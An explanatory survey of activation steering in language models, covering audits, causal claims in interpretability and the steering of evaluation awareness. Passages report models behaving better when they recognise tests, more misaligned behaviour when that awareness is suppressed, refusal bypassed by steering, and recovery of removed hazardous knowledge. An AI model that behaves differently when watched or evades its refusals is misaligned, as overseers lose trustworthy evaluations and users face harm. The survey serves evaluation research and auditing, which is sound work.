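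They also checked whether steering disturbs the rest of the decision. For credit decisions, they calculated how much of the variation in the outcome comes from each of the other variables, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and up to 0.07 for adding names. So the steered models still weigh the applicants' finances in the same way. But the check can't detect a vector that pushes every applicant equally towards "good", because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the shares. The slopes for random vectors of the same length would be a useful control.

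### Whether prompts are enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues argue that audits limited to inputs and outputs are not enough. There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, as the credit results illustrate. Auditors also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying problem.

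In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal tests help to predict what prompts can do. They took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been through training to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and measured how much of it they could recover with five prompt-side methods and six that change activations or weights. Where changing activations recovered more knowledge, prompts tended to as well. Adding results from internal tests to those from prompts also improved predictions of the worst prompt-side result, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

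Che and colleagues' strongest result is that the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-side method in 64 of the 65 versions. Fine-tuning could therefore give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. Steering can't be used the same way, because its results were only correlated with those of prompts. Fine-tuning also did less well against a prompt-side method that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from the researchers who ran the other tests, matching or beating it in 60 of the 65 versions. In a separate experiment on nine models trained to refuse or comply, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between internal and prompt-side results, though nine is a small sample. All the models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so other families may behave differently.

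The main objection to testing models by steering is that the failures it finds may never occur for users who can only send prompts. Mishra and colleagues tested a model with extra safety training that complied with 0% of harmful requests in one prompt-based test and 91% under steering. They conclude that evaluations should report the two rates separately.

The 0% result covers only one kind of prompt, though, and other prompts might do better. If a model's weights are public, the 91% describes a risk that already exists. If the model is closed, the 91% shows that refusal depends on internal states that steering can change, but whether a prompt can change them enough is still unknown.

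*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a related argument that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests show how the system would behave in practice, but only on the inputs the auditor tries. Tests that alter the activations don't guarantee this faithfulness. An audit can use steering to find a suspicious dependence and then prompts to measure its effect, as Cyberey and colleagues did for credit.

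### How developers steer their own closed models

Developers can do everything in the table with their own models. Anthropic has used steering to investigate evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers found Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become increasingly aware of evaluations, and that they ran steering experiments on this awareness before release. Mishra and colleagues report an 8% rate of misaligned behaviour under one of the vectors, but the figure is uncertain because the document they cite is about the earlier Claude 4 models.

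Anthropic did similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the results in the system card published with the model, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the representations of evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from an operator, but had limited effects on other tests. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than in previous models, but still called it modest.

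Anthropic gives two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may assist with misuse more readily when it treats a situation as real, in which case ordinary tests underestimate the risk. Or it may detect misuse partly from signs that a request is a test. Suspicious requests from real users would show the same signs, so suppressing the representation would remove a safeguard that normally works. thezvi remarks that it shouldn't be hard to test which explanation is right. One way would be to compare the model's unsteered behaviour on harmful requests from real use, and on tests it can't distinguish from them, with its steered behaviour on ordinary tests.

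The steering may also have been incomplete. It reduced how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but had much less effect on awareness the model didn't put into words. A small rise in misbehaviour could therefore mean that awareness has little effect on behaviour, or that much of the awareness remained. Steering with random vectors of the same length again controls for general disruption.

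Outside evaluators can check such results only if the developer gives them suitable access. To repeat an experiment on evaluation awareness, they need to record activations on their own prompts, choose the layer and strength, and add both their own vectors and random ones. Casper and colleagues reviewed external audits of leading systems in early 2024 and found that the publicly known ones had relied mainly on prompts and outputs. They suggest ways to let evaluators work with activations without leaking the weights, including special programming interfaces, secure research sites and legal agreements. If a developer offers "access" without mentioning activations, evaluators may only be able to prompt the model.

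## When control of a behaviour shows that a concept is represented

Suppose that a vector computed from honest and dishonest answers makes a model more honest, while random vectors of the same length don't. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that this result isn't enough to conclude that the model represents honesty and that the vector is its representation. The experiment has found what they call a control handle, something an experimenter can use to change the output. Representing honesty would mean that, when nobody intervenes, some internal variable carries information about honesty from one part of the model's computation to another.

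### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Refusal is their running example:

| Kind of claim | Question about refusal | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers? | An accurate probe | Whether the model uses the difference |
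| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Steering or ablation | Whether ordinary refusals work this way, and whether the effect extends to new kinds of requests |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this request, which it answered, if one activation had been different? | A comparison that holds everything else about the case fixed | What would happen on other requests |

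A steering curve shows that the output depends on α. This is evidence about interventions, and evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the kind below it. Joshi and colleagues give several reasons why the curve doesn't show a representation. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may come from a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. They want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of prompts and affects little besides its target, and ideally that it combines with other interventions as a causal model of the computation predicts.

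If adding the steering vector v makes the model refuse, v is sufficient for refusal under the tested conditions. To show that v is also necessary for an ordinary refusal, researchers have to remove v from a run in which the model would otherwise refuse and check whether it still does.

Counterfactual claims may be easier to test in a language model than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They describe such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because one has to hold fixed all the unobserved circumstances of the original case. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. But an experimenter with white-box access to a model can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed, change one activation and read the result. The harder part is working out which change in the activation corresponds to "if the model had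 been less honest", and the rerun doesn't settle that.

To see how often papers overstate their evidence, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure fell to 47.0% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". A language model did the main sorting, using rules that assign words to levels of causal claim. Under these rules, "encodes" and "represents" always count as counterfactual claims. So does "controls", although Joshi and colleagues accept that steering demonstrates control. The result measures wording, and they warn against taking it as a sign that the papers' findings are unreliable.

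### A variable that a probe can read but steering can't use

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction that tracks a concept well but barely affects the choices it should influence. The concept comes from the realization effect in behavioural economics, which is that people tend to take more risk after losing money on paper but less once the loss has been settled.

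The prompts described a gain or loss as either open or settled, and the models had to give a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Pooled over 25 models, the answers varied with the description but didn't follow the human pattern. For example, settled losses raised the models' wagers, whereas they lower people's wagers.

For the internal experiments, Walsh and Barkett used Gemma 3 4B. They computed a difference of means at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts and checked how often the settled prompt in a pair lay further along this direction than the open one:

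| Prompts | Pairs | Settled prompt further along v |
|---|---|---|
| Used to compute v | 756 | 89.2% |
| Held out, same kind | 756 | 91.1% |
| Asking for a wager or investment choice | 324 | 80.6% |
| Written by another model | 28 | 92.9% |
| Written by another model, asking for a choice | 12 | 75.0% |

So the activations contain information about whether an outcome is settled, but this information predicts little about the wager once other features of the prompts are taken into account. Prompts one standard deviation further along v had wagers 84 francs higher, but after Walsh and Barkett accounted for the subject, the amount and other features, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within pairs, the size of the difference along v had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in wagers and 0.00 with the difference in risk level.

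They then added v, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the strengths below, while Gemma answered 648 prompts. The averages cover the roughly 480 prompts with usable answers both with and without steering:

| Strength | Average change in wager (francs) | Average change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 11.80 | 0.094 |
| 50 | 7.24 | 0.013 |
| 75 | 8.21 | −0.025 |
| 100 | 15.24 | −0.050 |
| 150 | 12.80 | −0.080 |

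The median change was zero in every case. Steering in either direction raised the average wager slightly, which might happen with any disturbance of this size. Random vectors of the same length would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include them. The risk level, however, fell steadily from the negative steering strength to the largest positive one. That could be a real but tiny effect or noise, and the paper gives no confidence intervals to help tell which.

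Weak steering probably doesn't explain the result. On the prompts that ask for a choice, settled and open versions differ by 137 along v. If that figure is for v scaled to length 1, the largest steering strength, 150, slightly exceeds the natural difference. If it is for the unscaled difference of means, the natural difference is only about 7 on the scale of the steering strengths, and even the smallest strength is several times larger.

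The position of the vector could matter more. Walsh and Barkett added it only at the latest token, so the model could still use information from earlier tokens about whether the outcome was settled. They also tested only one layer of one model and limit their conclusion to this configuration.

In a further check, Gemma labelled each outcome as realized or paper. It answered "realized" for 12.0% of prompts at a steering strength of −100, 14.0% without steering and 19.8% at 100. The vector therefore had some effect on a direct judgement about the concept, but accuracy stayed near 52%, and some prompts mistakenly contained the instruction twice.

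These results are good evidence that an accurate readout doesn't guarantee control, but they don't show that Gemma never uses the variable. A more informative comparison would first measure how much Gemma's wagers change without steering when a prompt switches from open to settled. If they hardly change, any vector has little effect to reproduce.

### A direction that works through an unused pathway

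In the opposite case, an intervention changes the output through a part of the model that normally plays no role. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this by setting an activation's component along a direction to its value on another prompt. This operation, described earlier as a test of where a concept is held, can therefore also mislead.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. From an input x, it computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number is disconnected, because the output ignores it. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it were nonzero but is zero for every input, so only the third number passes x to the output.

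Suppose that the network runs on x = 1, and the experimenter replaces the component along one direction with its value from a run on x = 5:

| Direction replaced | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Disconnected, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Dormant, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Signal, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Disconnected plus dormant, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

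Replacing the disconnected or the dormant component alone has no effect, but replacing the component along their combined direction works as well as replacing the signal. The disconnected number differs between the two runs, so the component along the combined direction also differs, by 4/√2. Replacing that component adds (2, 2, 0), which leaves the number that the network actually uses unchanged. The 2 in the dormant position raises the output by 4.

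Steering makes this even easier, because the experimenter chooses the vector's strength and no longer needs the disconnected part. Adding (0, 2, 0) also changes the output from 1 to 5. It therefore matters how the experimenter found the vector. The difference of means between runs on x = 5 and x = 1 is (4, 0, 4), with a zero in the dormant position because that value is the same in every run. An optimiser, however, can find a dormant direction whenever that improves its score. Even a difference of means could activate something dormant in a later layer, particularly at a high strength.

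Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then say that John gave something to someone, where the right completion is "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads that record whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this information to predict the other name. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a direction that encodes the repeated name's position, once in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8.

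They replaced a component's value with its value from a sentence with the names in the other order, then measured what percentage of the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name disappeared. A result above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average after the replacement.

| What they replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
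| The same, after removing the direction's null part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Component along the null part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

This MLP maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later head, so "null" there means having no effect on the three heads known to use the position.

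In the MLP, the direction appears to carry about half of the lead. But swapping the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthens the correct answer, so this MLP doesn't help to convey the order of the names on ordinary sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't have stored anything about names. In the residual stream, all three corresponding results are similar, as expected if the model uses the direction. The residual stream is also safer in principle, since everything the earlier layers computed at that position passes through it.

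### How much of the objection survives

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see a direction with a null part as an ordinary result of how activations vary between inputs. They try to show that the direction that carries the signal in the copying network would also fail the test of removing the null part.

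Their calculation starts with (0, 0, 1) and removes its null part, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector in the replacement gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. But the replacement formula is meant for vectors of length 1, and this vector's length is about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives hidden numbers of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss.

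However, the corrected calculation doesn't fix the test in this network. Removing the null part from the misleading direction leaves a vector that also points along (0, 0.4, 0.2), so the misleading direction keeps its full effect too. A network with a single output responds to only one direction, and the test reduces every candidate to that one. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the example depend on the choice of coordinates. The GPT-2 experiment is more informative because the MLP has 768 outputs, so different candidates can behave differently.

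On GPT-2, Wu and colleagues point out that replacing the MLP component made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. But the replacement also reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%. That lead is normally about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and the reduction brings the odds to roughly 6 to 1. This is a substantial change in the model's confidence, though rarely enough to change its answer. The same percentage reduction would mean little if the two names had been almost equally likely to begin with.

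They also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues altered facts by fitting a separate direction to each pair of facts. Such a direction may work only for that pair, in which case it isn't evidence of how the model recalls facts in general. The criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

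The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found that the MLP's activations carry hardly any information about name order, and that attention in layer 8 writes most of it. They are right that a null part doesn't discredit a direction, because differences of means will often have one. Even so, a search can find a direction that changes the output through a component that has no such effect on ordinary inputs. Finding out what the model normally does therefore requires comparing the intervention with that component's natural contribution.

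### From a working vector to a concept

Claims about a steering vector form a rough order, and each needs its own tests:

| Claim | Tests that support it | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The vector changes the output | Comparison with unsteered text; graded response to α | Unsteered text scores the same, or v and −v have the same effect |
| It does so specifically | Random vectors of the same length; effects on other concepts | Random vectors work too, or other traits change as much |
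| The model uses this direction on ordinary inputs | Ablation on natural inputs; an effect at strengths within the natural range | Ablation changes nothing, or steering works only at extreme strengths |
| The direction is the concept | Transfer to new prompts; a second extraction method | The effect disappears elsewhere, or another method finds a vector that works separately |

The vector for settled outcomes in Gemma gives an accurate readout, but it does not clearly support the weakest claim, at least for wagers. The MLP direction in GPT-2 changes the output on new sentences, but the result of swapping the whole MLP activation is evidence against the claim that the model normally uses that direction.

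Ablation has to start from inputs where the concept is naturally present, such as formal letters when the concept is formality, because removing a direction from text that never contained the concept tests nothing. An ablation experiment also needs random directions as a control.

The claim that a direction is the concept also depends on the prompts used to find that direction. Joshi and colleagues give the example that if the honest prompts are also the more formal ones, the data fit the labels "honesty" and "formality" equally well. A second extraction method applied to the same prompts has the same problem, so a good test also changes the prompts.

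### A formality direction at layer 16

An invented example shows how much a good set of results can establish. An experimenter computes the vector v at layer 16 of a 32-layer model by subtracting the mean activation for casual requests from the mean for formal versions of the same requests. The vector has length 6. The activations' average component along v is 2 for casual requests and 8 for formal ones, and nearly all ordinary requests fall between −2 and 12. A judge scores the formality of each reply from 0 to 100, and the average changes below are accurate to about 2 points.

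| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| No steering | Replies to casual requests score 40; replies to formal versions score 75 |
| Steering casual requests at α = −1, 0.5, 1 and 2 | Formality changes by −11, 6, 12 and 23 |
| 20 random vectors of length 6 at α = 1 | Formality changes by 2 points at most |
| Other traits at α = 1 | Politeness rises by 9; sentiment and accuracy stay the same |
| Formal requests with the component along v set to the casual average | Formality falls from 75 to 63 |
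| Equally large changes in random directions | Formality falls from 75 to 74 |
| New kinds of text at α = 1 | Legal letters rise by 10, text messages by 11, dialogue in stories by 1 |
| Probe trained on the same requests, scaled to length 6 | Cosine similarity of 0.9 with v; formality rises by 12 |
| Difference of means from requests balanced for politeness, scaled to length 6 | Cosine similarity of 0.6 with v; formality rises by 15 and politeness by 2 |

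The vector v clearly changes the output. The score moves in both directions as α changes, and the unsteered score is far enough from either end of the scale to allow this. Random vectors have almost no effect, so the change is specific to v.

The effect of v isn't specific to formality, because politeness rises almost as much. The part of v that lies along the balanced vector is 0.6 times as long as that vector. If effects add up, this part raises formality by 9 points and politeness by about 1. The rest of v accounts for the remaining 3 points of formality and 8 of politeness, so a large part of v concerns politeness. The probe did not reveal this because it was trained on the same unbalanced requests.

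To test whether the model uses v without steering, the experimenter can replace the component along v in formal requests with its average value in casual requests, which keeps it within its natural range. This removes 12 of the 35 points that separate formal from casual replies, while random changes remove 1 point. The result supports the claim that the model uses something along v for about a third of the difference. That something could be politeness, so the experimenter should repeat the replacement with the balanced vector on balanced requests.

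Steering at α = 1 raises an average casual request's component to 8, the formal average, and also gives relevant evidence. At α = 2 the component reaches 14, beyond almost all ordinary requests. The extra 11 points are useful to someone who wants formal text but are weaker evidence of how the model normally produces it. Even at α = 1, only this component has a typical value, and almost certainly no prompt produces the complete activation.

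The results don't support calling v the model's concept of formality. About two thirds of the natural difference remains after the replacement, so other directions, layers or token positions must contribute. The vector has no detectable effect on dialogue in stories, and the balanced vector steers formality better with fewer side effects. If the replacement also works with the balanced vector, we can conclude at most that its direction at layer 16 contributes to the formality of letters and messages. Further experiments at other layers would be needed to show where the model computes formality.

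### When a control handle is enough

Many uses of steering don't require the stronger claims. A company that wants formal customer letters can use the balanced vector as long as it works on those letters and does no noticeable damage, even if a hundred other vectors would work equally well.

Joshi and colleagues partly agree. They propose that steering may only require identifying the group of directions that belong to related concepts, without separating them. Editing a single fact requires the individual directions. By this standard, a formality vector that can't be told apart from the vectors for some related concepts may still be good enough for steering.

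Prediction doesn't require a unique vector. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues predicted answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, and it would be equally useful if a different vector had given the same curve. In the credit audit by Cyberey and colleagues, steering suggested a bias, and ordinary prompts containing first names then confirmed it. That confirmation didn't depend on having found a unique direction for gender in the model.

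A causal claim can also hold when several steering vectors have nearly the same effect. These vectors share the component that produces the effect, so evidence that the model uses this component applies to all of them, even if no experiment can distinguish between them.

A method that meets a purely practical standard on the tested prompts may fail on others. In the two-token model, two vectors with identical effects on one prompt had different effects on another. Joshi and colleagues cite real failures of this kind, including edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question. They argue that knowing what a method has identified, and under which assumptions, helps predict such failures.

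That argument is persuasive when nobody can test every situation in advance, as with a safety measure that must withstand new attacks. But assumptions about how concepts vary can fail in a new setting just as a vector can, and checking them may be no easier than testing the vector there. Sparse shift autoencoders are backed by an identification theorem, but Mueller and colleagues still found large side effects when they steered with the autoencoders' features. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive robustness testing partly addresses the problem, and leave it to future work to show that their framework predicts failures before they happen. For a customer-letter tool, testing directly on many kinds of letters is probably a better use of effort.
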